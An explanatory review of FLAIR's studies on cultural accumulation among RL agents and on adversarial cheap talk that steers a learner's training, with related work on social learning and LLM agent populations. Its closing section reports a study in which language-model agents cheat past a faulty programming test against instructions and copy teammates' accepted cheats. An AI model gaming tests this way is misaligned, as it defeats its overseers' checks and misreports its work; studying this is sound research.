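# How learning agents influence one another: FLAIR's work on cultural accumulation and adversarial cheap talk

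## The two studies and the ideas they rest on

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an artificial agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers often train one agent at a time, but an agent that learns alongside others can pick up good or bad habits from them. FLAIR, Jakob Foerster's research group at the University of Oxford, has published two studies of this kind of influence. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an agent able only to append irrelevant messages to what a learner observes can slow the learner's training, speed it up, or make it possible to steer the learner after training. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), agents watched their predecessors and also explored for themselves. They improved over generations and ended up outperforming a single agent with the same total amount of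 experience.

### Reinforcement learning in a maze

In a simple example, an agent has to find a target in a small maze. At each time step the maze is in some *state* (where the agent and the target are). The agent takes an *action*, such as a step or a turn, and receives a number, the *reward*. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a maze with rewards of +1 for reaching the target, −0.001 for hitting a wall and −0.04 for every time step. The *return* is the total reward over a run. A ten-step route that hits no walls therefore has a return of about 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.6, and a twenty-step route about 0.2. Nobody tells the agent the route, so this difference is its only incentive to take the shorter one. Its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, starts out more or less random, and training shifts it towards actions that led to high returns.

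The goal of training is to maximise J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, θ is the set of adjustable numbers (the *weights*) inside the policy, E is an average over the randomness in a run, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Both FLAIR studies use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to train their learners. PPO is a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small, limited steps.

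An agent that sees the whole maze from above can choose well from the current view alone. If it sees only the view from where it stands, two corridors that look identical may require opposite turns. This problem is called *partial observability*. The usual remedy is to give the agent's network a memory, an internal state that it updates at every step, so that the agent's action depends on what came before as well as on the current view. Partial observability also makes other agents worth watching, because their movements can reveal what the learner cannot see.

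If another agent's policy never changes, the learner can treat that agent as part of the environment, and the ordinary theory still applies. If the other agent is learning too, the rules of the environment change as it learns. Both FLAIR studies avoid this problem in the same way. The predecessors in the accumulation study have finished learning before anyone watches them, and the rule that produces the messages in the cheap talk study stays fixed throughout a learner's training.

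In a small maze, an agent can store what it has learned in a table with a separate entry for every state, so correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. A table is impractical for camera images, so researchers use a *function approximator*, usually a neural network, which computes all the entries from shared weights. The simplest version estimates the value of a state as v(s) = w·x(s), where x(s) is a list of numbers describing the state and w is a list of weights. If a correction at state s changes the weights by a·x(s), for some small number a, the estimate for a different state s′ changes by a times the product x(s)·x(s′). A table is the special case in which every state has its own slot in the list, so this product is zero for any two different states.

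In a neural network, an update for one situation almost always changes the outputs for others, because they share parameters. What the agent learns in one corridor can therefore help it in a similar one, but it can also spoil what the agent had right elsewhere. The cheap talk study depends entirely on this effect. Lu and colleagues prove that no message can affect a learner that uses a table if the table initially treats all messages alike.

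### Learning in the weights and learning in context

Training changes an agent's weights, which Cook and colleagues call *in-weights* learning. An agent with memory can also learn after training has stopped. Its weights stay frozen, but experience still changes its internal state and therefore its behaviour. This is *in-context* learning, and the network must first be trained to use its memory this way.

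RL² is a method for doing that. Duan and colleagues draw a maze at random and let the agent attempt it several times. At every step the network receives its view of the maze together with its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an attempt. The memory carries over from one attempt to the next, and the researchers wipe it only when they draw a new maze. What they maximise is the total reward over all the attempts, so it pays to spend the first attempt searching and then to head straight for the target, which an agent that forgot its search could not do. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the weights slowly, over a great many mazes, until the memory carries out the fast learning within each one. (Cook and colleagues call each attempt a *trial* and the whole series an *episode*, the reverse of Duan and colleagues' usage.)

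Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms with unknown odds. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² collected an average reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems, and 49.9 for picking at random. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to copy that method's choices, so its memory was adequate and the weak point was the slow outer training. The accumulation study uses RL² agents as the single-lifetime baseline for in-context learning, so whether other agents beat them depends partly on how well their outer training went.

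### Learning by watching

*Social learning* is learning by observing other agents. In the work that led up to the accumulation study, the learner gets no reward for copying others, unlike in imitation learning, where a developer collects an expert's demonstrations and trains the agent to reproduce them.

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) put a learner and a teacher into two rooms with a target in one of eight corners. The teacher always had the target's location. When the learner could also see the target, the teacher made no difference to the learner's final performance. When the researchers hid the target, a lone learner could do no better than visit the corners in turn, but a learner that could see the teacher learned to follow it, simply because following led to reward.

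In a version where the learner saw only its surroundings, it learned to do little except follow the teacher. When the teacher was absent, it took any target in view and otherwise waited in the starting room for the teacher to appear. Borsa and colleagues fixed this by hiding the teacher with a probability that rose in stages from 0.25 to 1, after which the agent could do the task alone. Cook and colleagues later used a similar method.

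Borsa and colleagues' teacher had information that the learner lacked. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) studied experts that were only more skilled, and found that ordinary RL agents mostly fail to learn from them. This is because a policy-gradient method changes the weights in proportion to Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)·Rₜ, where ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction that makes the action aₜ more likely and Rₜ is the return. If a novice watches an expert open a locked door but earns no reward during that run, every Rₜ is zero, so the sum is zero and the weights don't change. Ndousse and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict its next observation as well. When the expert does something unexpected, the prediction error changes the weights even if the novice earns no reward.

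They tested this on a grid with three identical-looking goals that agents must visit in a hidden order, scoring +1 for a correct goal and −1.5 for a wrong one. Agents on their own settled for the one guaranteed point from the first goal, and so did ordinary agents placed with experts. With the prediction task added, most training runs ended above the experts' score, though some failed to learn. The successful novices hung back while the expert took the penalties for wrong guesses, then followed once the order was clear. This works for the novice, but it is a problem for chaining generations together, because no generation will discover anything new if each waits for the previous one to explore.

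Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, moved the ordered-goals task into a simulated 3D world and made the expert come and go at random during training, so that the agent had to remember what it had seen. They measured transmission as the agent's gain over its solo score, divided by the expert's score, and averaged the result over one condition in which the expert stays throughout and another in which it leaves halfway. An agent that only follows gets 1 in the first condition and 0.5 in the second, which averages to 0.75. An agent that also remembers averages 1. In a simple version of the task, the agent's transmission score rose during training to 0.75 and then close to 1, before falling back towards 0 as the agent became able to work out the order by experiment and no longer needed the expert.

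The finished agents could imitate a human player in worlds they had never seen, though the researchers tested only one human, a member of their own team. When an expert showed the agents a wrong route, they followed it and kept repeating it after the expert had left. Bhoopchand and colleagues attributed this weakness to training with near-perfect experts and recommended adding noisy ones. Cook and colleagues trained their in-context learners with deliberately imperfect demonstrators.

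Cook and colleagues point out that all this work involves only one handover from expert to student, with no student going on to become the next student's expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues had named generational training as a natural extension, and one of them, Edward Hughes, is also an author of the 2024 study.

### Shaping another learner

The idea of influence through messages comes instead from economics. Economists call talk *cheap* when it is free and binds nobody, so that it can matter only through how the listener interprets it. Lu and colleagues cite Crawford and Sobel's 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission* for the term. In that paper's model, the sender has information that the receiver lacks. In the FLAIR version, the *Adversary*, the agent that writes the messages, computes each one from a state that the *Victim*, the learner, already sees in full, so the messages give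 the Victim no new information.

The study is more closely related to work on *opponent shaping*, which means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how another agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such method, LOLA, and tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players score −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other scores −3. Two ordinary learners, each treating the other as a fixed part of the environment, drift into mutual defection and average −1.98 per round.

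An ordinary learner adjusts its weights, θ₁, to improve its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ is the opponent's weights. A LOLA agent instead improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. Because that step depends on θ₁, the agent can influence it by changing its own play. Two LOLA agents usually arrived at tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) and averaged −1.06. However, the method needs the opponent's weights and assumes a particular learning rule. When Foerster and colleagues made the agents estimate those weights from behaviour, the agents cooperated less in a coin-collecting game, taking coins of their own colour about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% when they had full access to the weights.

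Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed the need for access to the opponent's internals. Their method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a larger game. Each move in the larger game is a choice of policy for an entire episode of the small game, after which the opponent updates. The score is the total over many such moves (100 in the prisoner's dilemma), and a general-purpose optimiser searches for good play. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS plays tit-for-tat against an ordinary learner until the learner cooperates consistently, then switches between extortion and outright defection.

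The cheap talk study keeps this design but limits the shaper further. An outer optimiser again scores the shaper on the outcome of a learner's full training, without access to the learner's weights. An M-FOS agent can change its opponent's rewards through its own moves, whereas the Adversary cannot act in the environment. It can only have an effect through how the Victim learns.

### Authors and dates

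Chris Lu and Jakob Foerster co-wrote both studies. They wrote the cheap talk paper with Timon Willi and Alistair Letcher and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. The accumulation paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Jonathan Cook and Lu contributed equally to it, and Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind are co-authors.

The later paper cites the earlier one only once, in half a sentence about future work. Cook and colleagues suggest that agents could "learn to influence the learning process of other agents" for cultural transmission, citing both M-FOS and the cheap talk paper. Neither study contains such an experiment.

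FLAIR has since become part of the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD). In June 2026 the University of Oxford announced in *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* that Foerster would lead BOLD, one of two new labs that share £60 million of public money over six years. According to the university's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*, BOLD combines FLAIR with four other groups, WhiRL, DARK, AIRL and LASP, and Foerster is its Founding Director. Its members come from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London.

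## Accumulation within an agent's memory

Cook and colleagues wanted each generation of agents to learn from the last and then do better. For the method to count as a success, the chain of generations also had to beat one agent that had the whole chain's experience to itself. For G generations, each with experience T, they write this condition (their Equation 1) as

R_T(π_G, M | f(π_{G−1} | …, π_1)) > R_{G·T}(π_1, M).

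The left side is the return of the last generation's policy, π_G, on a set M of unfamiliar environments, after that generation's own experience T. The function f is the process that makes each generation depend on the one before. The right side is the return of a single agent that has no predecessors but gets G·T of experience. For agents that learn in context, T is one episode, which is a series of trials on the same puzzle. With five generations of four trials each, an agent that has had four trials and a predecessor to watch must outperform one that has had twenty trials alone.

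An ideal agent working alone could always match a chain with one agent per generation, because it could make the same discoveries in the same order without losing any between generations. So if the chain does better, either real agents make poor use of a long lifetime or the chain had some other help.

### Three puzzles with hidden information

In *Memory Sequence*, an agent predicts a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits, one digit at a time. It earns +1 for a correct digit and −1 for a wrong one. The in-context experiments use only three possible digits and give each agent four trials. According to the paper's appendix, a wrong answer ends the trial, although the main text describes episodes of fixed length. If a wrong answer does end the trial and all digits are equally likely, even an agent that forgets nothing gains only about one digit per trial, because it makes zero, one or two wrong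 guesses, with equal probability, before it finds each new digit. By its fourth trial it gets 3.3 digits right on average, which leaves most of the sequence for later generations.

Cook and colleagues modelled Memory Sequence on an experiment with people. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017), Cornish, Dale and colleagues asked 80 students, in eight chains of ten, to memorise 15 short strings of consonants. Each student's answers became the strings that the next student memorised. The number of correctly recalled strings rose from 3.5 in the first generation to 7.9 in the tenth. The average length of the strings rose only from 3.93 letters to 4.21, which was not statistically significant, although Cook and colleagues describe the result as an increase in the length of the recalled strings. The strings had become easier to remember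 because they shared more and more pairs and triples of letters. In Memory Sequence the digits never change, so agents can improve only by learning more of them.

*Goal Sequence* takes place on a 7 × 7 grid with three types of goal, which the agent must reach in a hidden order. The agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells directly in front of it, and at each step it moves forward, turns left or turns right. It receives +1 for reaching the correct next goal and −1 for reaching an incorrect one. An episode has four trials of 30 steps. In the earlier task that Ndousse and colleagues used, the order of the goals repeated in a cycle, so an agent that knew the cycle had nothing left to discover. The order in Goal Sequence does not repeat, so later generations can add to what earlier ones learned.

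The third task is a version of the *Travelling Salesperson Problem*, in which the agent must visit every city by a short route without seeing where some or all of the cities are. There are six cities at random points in a square with sides of length 1, and the agent gets eight trials. Moving to an unvisited city at distance d earns (√2 − d)/√2, where √2 is the square's diagonal. A city 0.2 away earns 0.86, and a city 1.0 away earns 0.29. If the agent chooses a city twice, it loses 1 point and the trial ends. There are 120 possible orders from a given starting city, so the agent cannot try them all in eight trials.

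In each task, the puzzle is random but then stays the same for all the generations in a chain.

### Training beside a noisy oracle

Before a chain can start, the agents must be able to learn from others within a single episode. Cook and colleagues train this ability with a modified version of RL² (their Algorithm 1). They add an *oracle*, a demonstrator with a fixed policy that sees the full state of the environment, including what the task hides from the learner. Training otherwise works as in RL², with K trials on each random puzzle. In trial k, counting from 0, the oracle is visible at each time step with probability 1 − k/(K − 1).

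With four trials, the probability that the oracle is present is 1 in the first, then 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the learner is alone in the last trial. The oracle's presence is drawn again at every time step, so in the second trial it is absent at random on about a third of the steps.

The demonstrator fades out because every learner will later have to serve as a demonstrator itself. An agent that could only follow would have nothing to demonstrate once its own demonstrator had gone. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a DeepMind paper by Bhoopchand and colleagues, uses an expert that comes and goes for a similar reason. It lists this "expert dropout" among the minimal ingredients for cultural transmission, along with memory and a bias of attention towards the expert.

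The noise is meant to keep the learner exploring. If the oracle were always right, copying it would always be best, and the learner would never need to find out anything for itself. Cook and colleagues add the noise by corrupting the oracle's information, so its mistakes still look purposeful. For example, an oracle with the wrong goal order walks straight to the wrong goal. The learner has to use its own rewards to judge whether the oracle is worth following. It receives no bonus for copying and, unlike Ndousse and colleagues' agents, doesn't need an extra prediction task.

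### Passing on memory with the weights frozen

After training, the oracle is gone and the weights stay frozen while Algorithm 2 runs the chain of generations. All agents in every generation use the same network and differ only in what their memories contain.

In Memory Sequence and the salesperson task, a generation consists of three agents, each in its own copy of the puzzle. They start with blank memories and go through the K trials with a member of the previous generation in place of the oracle, fading from view on the same schedule. Algorithm 2 copies each agent's memory at the start of the last trial, then gives the next generation's demonstrator the copy from the agent that earned the highest reward in that trial. It reloads this memory at the start of every trial, so the new agents see their predecessor repeat its final trial. The predecessor cannot see them, because it has been trained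 to expect to be alone in a final trial. The first generation cannot learn anything from its demonstrator, whose memory is blank.

As an illustration, suppose that a Memory Sequence puzzle begins 2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1. Agent A belongs to the first generation and agent B to the second, and B sees A's answer, when A is visible, before giving its own. One possible course of events is this (✗ marks a wrong answer, which ends the trial):

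| Agent | Trial | Chance of seeing predecessor | Answers | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 (blank memory) | 2, 1✗ | 0 |
| A | 2 | 2/3 (blank memory) | 2, 2✗ | 0 |
| A | 3 | 1/3 (blank memory) | 2, 0, 1, 0✗ | 2 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 2, 0, 1, 2✗ | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2, 0, 1, 2✗ | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | 2, 0, 1, 1, 1✗ | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1/3 | 2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0✗ | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 0✗ | 5 |

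B gets A's three digits in its first trial and can use the other three trials to extend them. But some of what A knew is lost. When Algorithm 2 stored A's memory, A had already ruled out 0 as the fourth digit. B sees only A's answers, so it can't know this and might have wasted a trial on 0. Similarly, B guessed the sixth digit after Algorithm 2 had stored its memory, so the third generation will watch a version of B that has to guess that digit again.

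### Results

Cook and colleagues ran each experiment with 10 random seeds and tested all agents on puzzles outside the training set. They compared the chains with two RL² baselines, one trained on episodes as long as a single generation and one on episodes as long as the whole chain. They report the in-context results only as curves, so only the direction of the differences is clear.

On Memory Sequence, the chains ended above both baselines and above the noisy oracles the agents had trained with, so the agents were doing more than reproducing what they had seen in training. On Goal Sequence, the chains again clearly outperformed RL². Within each generation, though, performance usually dropped slightly in the last trial or two, when the predecessor was mostly or entirely out of view, so the agents still depended somewhat on having someone to follow. The drop matters because the last trial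 is the one the next generation watches.

On the salesperson task, routes became shorter over the generations. For one map, Cook and colleagues give lengths of 20.6 for generation 0, 17.4 for generation 4 and 13.1 for generation 7. These figures can't come from the six-city setting described above, because no route through six cities in that square can be longer than 6√2, or about 8.5. The map must have more cities or a larger scale, so it is best taken as an illustration of the trend.

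The oracle's accuracy during training mattered a great deal. On Memory Sequence, the chains did worse if the agents had trained with oracles that were either very accurate or too random. Cook and colleagues argue that agents with an excellent oracle come to rely on it and don't learn to explore, while agents with a very poor one never learn that watching others is useful. This is plausible, but they infer it from the final scores and don't measure exploration separately. In imitation learning, by contrast, better demonstrations generally produce better students. Ndousse and colleagues had already found that novices could benefit from both imperfect and near-optimal experts.

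The best level of noise depends on the task. Goal Sequence needed more accurate oracles than Memory Sequence, though still imperfect ones, probably because its agents must first find the demonstrator and then keep it in view. Researchers would therefore have to tune the noise for each new task.

### Other explanations for the chain's advantage

The chains had several advantages over the baselines, including training with an oracle, a demonstrator that could see everything. The RL² agents trained without one, and no oracle is present during the test. Oracle training can't explain why later generations improve on the first, since all generations share the same weights. It could explain part of the chains' lead over RL², because it may produce a better network. Giving that same network one long lifetime alone would test this directly, but Cook and colleagues do not report such a test.

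Cook and colleagues also chose the demonstrator themselves, by comparing the agents' scores. Choosing the best of three would tend to raise performance over generations even if the members of each generation only equalled their demonstrator on average. (If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.) People and other animals have to work out for themselves whom to imitate, often from signs of prestige. In Memory Sequence, Cook and colleagues came closer to this by letting agents watch the entire previous generation. But they sorted the predecessors by performance, in both training and testing, so an agent only had to learn which position in the list to trust.

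Without this kind of selection, performance can decline along a chain. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents learned ten games over ten generations, with each generation passing advice to the next in words. Performance rose in every game the agents had not mastered in the first generation. But in two games, some later generations did worse than earlier ones, which the paper links to the fragility of relying on a single teacher.

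The baselines are also weak. On the salesperson task, the RL² agent trained on long episodes made no meaningful progress, so Cook and colleagues show only the one trained on short episodes. Because all agents run for the same number of trials in the test, this agent had to continue well past the length of its training episodes. The result shows that a chain can work where training a single agent for a long lifetime fails, which is useful in practice but weaker than beating a competent agent with the same total experience.

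A recent experiment with language models suggests that accumulation depends heavily on the single agent. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules and made a comparison similar to Equation 1. One agent played eight lives and kept its whole history, while a chain of eight agents played one life each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain. Over the last four lives, gpt-6.1-sol averaged 4.41 out of 5 alone and 3.77 in the chain. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did only about as well as the single agent had after four lives.

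Liu then varied what the agents passed on, using the ten worlds where each model's loss was greatest. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, the chain did about as well as the single agent. When the next agent still got only a 300-character note but its writer could consult the full record, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss. Most of the loss therefore came from writing each note based on the previous one. A rule that takes several lives to work out never reaches the note, because no writer has seen enough to state it. The digit that A had ruled out in the Memory Sequence example is lost in a similar way.

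The two studies differ too much for Liu's result to contradict the earlier one. Liu's models weren't specially trained to learn from predecessors, nobody selected the best member of each generation, and every life took place in a new version of the world. But Liu's single agents could make good use of a long history, and under those conditions the handovers hurt more than they helped.

### Training language models to learn from a teacher

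Jonathan Cook has since applied the idea of training with a better-informed partner to language models at Google DeepMind. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, turned mathematics problems into conversations between a student and a teacher. The student was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters. The teacher could be a frozen copy of the same model, because its advantage was having the correct answer. When the student made a mistake, the teacher gave guidance and the student tried again.

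The researchers trained the student by RL on 2,000 competition problems, with at most four turns per conversation. They rewarded only conversations in which the student reached a correct solution, with a discount of 0.7 per turn to favour early solutions. They then tested it on 500 other problems with up to ten turns, and it kept improving after the fourth turn. A model trained by RL to answer in a single turn did about as well on the first attempt but fell further behind as the conversation went on, even when it trained on four times as many attempts per problem. Using a stronger teacher helped considerably in the test but made little difference during training.

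The student also improved on a kind of conversation it had not trained on, in which the user reveals a mathematics problem piece by piece. Its score rose from 62.7 to 69.9, compared with 63.7 after single-turn RL, but remained far below the 94.1 it scored when it was given the whole problem at once. After training on mathematics alone, the student also made better use of feedback from software tests when programming.

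*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with Cook as joint first author, draws an explicit parallel with RL². With the same kind of training, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard mathematics problems. Klissarov and colleagues also trained a model to predict the teacher's criticism without seeing the answer, and it could then correct some of its own mistakes without a teacher. Both studies involve one teacher and one student, and no trained student goes on to teach a successor.

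## Accumulation across whole training runs

In the experiments described so far, the agents' weights stayed frozen and only their memories changed. Cook and colleagues also built a version in which a generation lasts a whole training run and the agents store what they learn in their weights. These agents never train beside an all-seeing oracle, so oracle demonstrations can't explain their results.

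### Watching a predecessor while training

Under Algorithm 3, every agent in a new generation starts with random weights and trains with ordinary PPO in its own copy of the environment. A trained agent from the previous generation acts in the same environment with its weights fixed, though the first generation has an untrained network instead. As in the in-context experiments, the learner sees this demonstrator less often as time goes on, but here the decline is spread over the whole of training. At training step t of T, counting from 0, the learner sees it with probability 1 − t/(T − 1) at each time step. By the last step the demonstrator is never visible, so the learner must have stored anything useful in its own weights. Cook and colleagues then compare the agents' returns in the final episode and use the best agent as the demonstrator for the next generation.

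On Memory Sequence, the learners again watch the whole previous generation, but they have to work out from their own rewards which agents to copy. Sorting the predecessors by performance would make no difference here, because a new network has not learned which positions in the list hold the better agents.

Older generational methods make the student imitate its teacher. In *policy distillation*, developers train the student to match the teacher's outputs. When they combine this with RL, a typical objective is

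J(θ) − λ·H, where H = −Σₐ π_teacher(a|s) log π_student(a|s).

For a given teacher, H is smallest when the student gives every action the same probability as the teacher does, and λ sets how much this matching counts. *Kickstarting*, a method from 2018, uses such a term to speed up a new agent's early training, then lets the term's influence fall. Algorithm 3 has no such term, so a learner copies its predecessor only if copying earns reward.

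A student trained to match a teacher's outputs gets information even when it earns no reward, but the developer needs access to the teacher's policy, and the student also picks up the teacher's mistakes. The learner in Algorithm 3 only needs to see what its predecessor does, but it first has to discover that watching is useful. Cook and colleagues argue that their approach is more flexible because the agent can learn how much to imitate, but they don't test it against distillation or kickstarting.

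### Results on the three tasks

Cook and colleagues compared the chains with single agents that trained without interruption for as long as several generations.

| Task | What stays fixed throughout training | Steps per generation | Agents per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Sequence | A sequence of up to 24 digits, with ten possible digits | 100,000 | 5 | One generation of accumulation beat a single run five generations long |
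| Goal Sequence | The order of the goals, but not their positions | Not stated | 4 | The chain beat a single run as long as four accumulation steps |
| Travelling salesperson | The positions of 24 cities | 300,000 | 8 | Two generations beat a single run five generations long, but later ones added little |

(The paper's appendix gives the number of agents in the salesperson task as eight in one place and five in another.)

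The Memory Sequence result seems odd at first because systematic search easily solves the task. A wrong answer doesn't end the attempt in this version, so an agent could answer 0 at every position in the first attempt, 1 at every position in the second, and so on, and know the whole sequence after ten attempts. The single agent had 500,000 steps, or roughly 21,000 attempts at a 24-digit sequence, but it failed to use that experience and did worse than the chain.

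Cook and colleagues don't explain why progress slowed on the salesperson task. One possible reason is that an agent can correct one digit of a sequence without changing the others, whereas improving a route may require changing several legs at once. A learner that starts by following its predecessor's route may therefore find only small improvements.

### Primacy bias and resets

Cook and colleagues attribute the single agents' failure to *primacy bias*, a tendency to fit early experience so closely that later learning suffers. The term comes from *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated four-legged robot. They let an agent collect 100 data points, updated its network on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

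In a second experiment, the researchers took an agent that had failed because it updated its network nine times per step, and trained a fresh network on the data that agent had collected. The fresh network learned quickly, which showed that the data were good enough and the problem was in the old network.

Their remedy is to periodically reset the last layers of the network to random values while keeping the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience from which the agent learns. On 26 Atari games, this raised the score of one algorithm, SPR, from 0.380 to 0.478, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human's score. Emptying the buffer as well greatly harmed performance.

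Each new generation in Algorithm 3 starts with a fresh network, which amounts to a complete reset. PPO has no replay buffer, but the predecessor may serve a similar purpose because it keeps the old knowledge available while the new network learns.

To test their explanation, Cook and colleagues periodically reset the last two layers of the policy network on Memory Sequence. Resetting helped a single agent, and combining it with accumulation gave higher returns than either method alone. In the combined version, only the second generation started from scratch, so that it could learn to watch others. Later generations used resets instead, which implies that they inherited the network's earlier layers. The combined result therefore mixes learning by watching with inheriting weights directly.

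The resets show that the networks had become stuck, but not why. Nikishin and colleagues studied algorithms that reuse old data many times, whereas PPO discards its data after a few passes. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that methods like PPO also gradually lose the ability to fit new data, and that some remedies developed for other settings fail for them. But according to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have largely moved from early overfitting as an explanation to causes they can measure, such as units in the network that stop responding and weights that grow too large.

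The single agents may also have stopped exploring. Suppose an agent gives the same wrong digit at some position with probability 0.9999 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. It will try the correct digit about once in 90,000 attempts, and even the long run has only about 21,000 attempts. The penalty for the wrong digit no longer changes the agent's behaviour, because PPO compares each outcome with the agent's prediction, which already includes the penalty. Resetting the last layers would make its answers random again. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a link between how random a PPO agent's actions are and its loss of plasticity, though for continuous actions rather than choices such as digits. Cook and colleagues don't measure any of these possible causes.

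### How much experience the chains had

Equation 1 sets the single agent's experience equal to the total for one agent per generation, but each generation contains several agents, each of which trains for the full length. If the Memory Sequence result refers to the second generation, the first with trained predecessors to watch, the chain had used 2 × 5 × 100,000 = 1 million steps by that point, twice as many as a single run five generations long. On the salesperson task, two generations of eight agents used 4.8 million steps, compared with 1.5 million for the single run.

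Cook and colleagues don't say whether they also trained several long runs and kept the best. The instructions for their code, as listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Cultural Accumulation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), don't describe the single-run baseline either. If there was only one long run for each chain, the chains had more total experience, and on Goal Sequence they also benefited from using the best of four agents as the demonstrator. Counting one agent per generation makes sense for measuring elapsed time, since the agents in a generation can train in parallel, but it is less convincing as a measure of total experience.

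The improvement from the first generation to the second still shows that having trained predecessors helped, because both generations had the same number of agents and the same amount of training, and differed only in whom they could watch. It remains uncertain whether a chain of generations beats other ways of using the same total amount of training. One useful comparison would be to train as many fresh agents as the whole chain contains, with nobody to watch, and keep the best.

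The experiments also don't test whether the agents can apply what they have learned to new tasks. Equation 1 refers to unfamiliar environments, but the agents face the same sequence or map throughout, with no separate test. On Memory Sequence, a predecessor's behaviour reveals part of the answer. Goal Sequence is somewhat more demanding, because the goals move between episodes and the agent has to find them each time, but their order never changes. On two of the three tasks, the agents pass on the solution to a single puzzle, although Cook and colleagues describe in-weights accumulation as the gradual accumulation of skills.

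### Accumulation in populations of language models

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) presents the closest counterpart with language models, a system called POLIS made up of four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters each. The models solve problems independently, and a solution enters their shared memory only if every other model judges it correct. All four then train on the stored solutions. Averaged over four mathematics and science benchmarks, the models gained between 8.8 and 18.9 percentage points.

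Without checking by peers, average accuracy fell from 54.8% to 37.8%, below the 41.5% the four models averaged before this training. A population that trains on its own unchecked work can therefore get worse. However, POLIS has no generations in Cook and colleagues' sense, because the same four models continue throughout.

*TerraLingua* (2026) does have turnover in its population. Twenty language-model agents start on a grid with scarce food, live for at most 100 time steps, can reproduce, and can leave written notes that outlast them. Agents wrote an average of 5.31 notes each when others could read them and 3.29 when nobody could. Some later notes built on earlier ones. For example, proposals to cooperate developed into a formal protocol for sharing energy.

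More notes do not necessarily mean more useful knowledge. Populations survived longer when the notes were unreadable, averaging 2,251 time steps compared with 1,671 when they were readable. The researchers suggest that this was because the agents had less to process. They used another language model to judge how the notes were related, and they did not compare the populations with a single long-lived agent.

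Liu's experiment includes that comparison, and the chains of note-writing agents scored lower than the single agent. The gap was larger in worlds that took longer to understand. For gpt-6.1-sol, it was 0.03 points out of 5 in worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, but 1.01 points in worlds that it solved after the fourth life or never. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note preserved it in 89% of cases, but when a rule was missing, the next note added it in only 14%.

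### Copying a teammate's cheating

Agents that learn from others can also copy behaviour that their developers don't want. Cook and colleagues choose demonstrators by score, so if the score has a flaw, a chain could pass on behaviour that exploits it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a related problem in teams of language-model agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. They could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

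Working alone, 7% of agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The weights never changed, so this influence came entirely from the agents' context.

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or simply because it shows them a method that works. Vaid found support for both explanations. Agents were much less likely to copy the same code when only its label was changed from accepted to, for example, rejected, which points to permission. But most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected, which suggests that the method mattered too. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents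 cheated after seeing a cheat in the record.

One exception was Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating, but much less when the record showed a cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of warned agents cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

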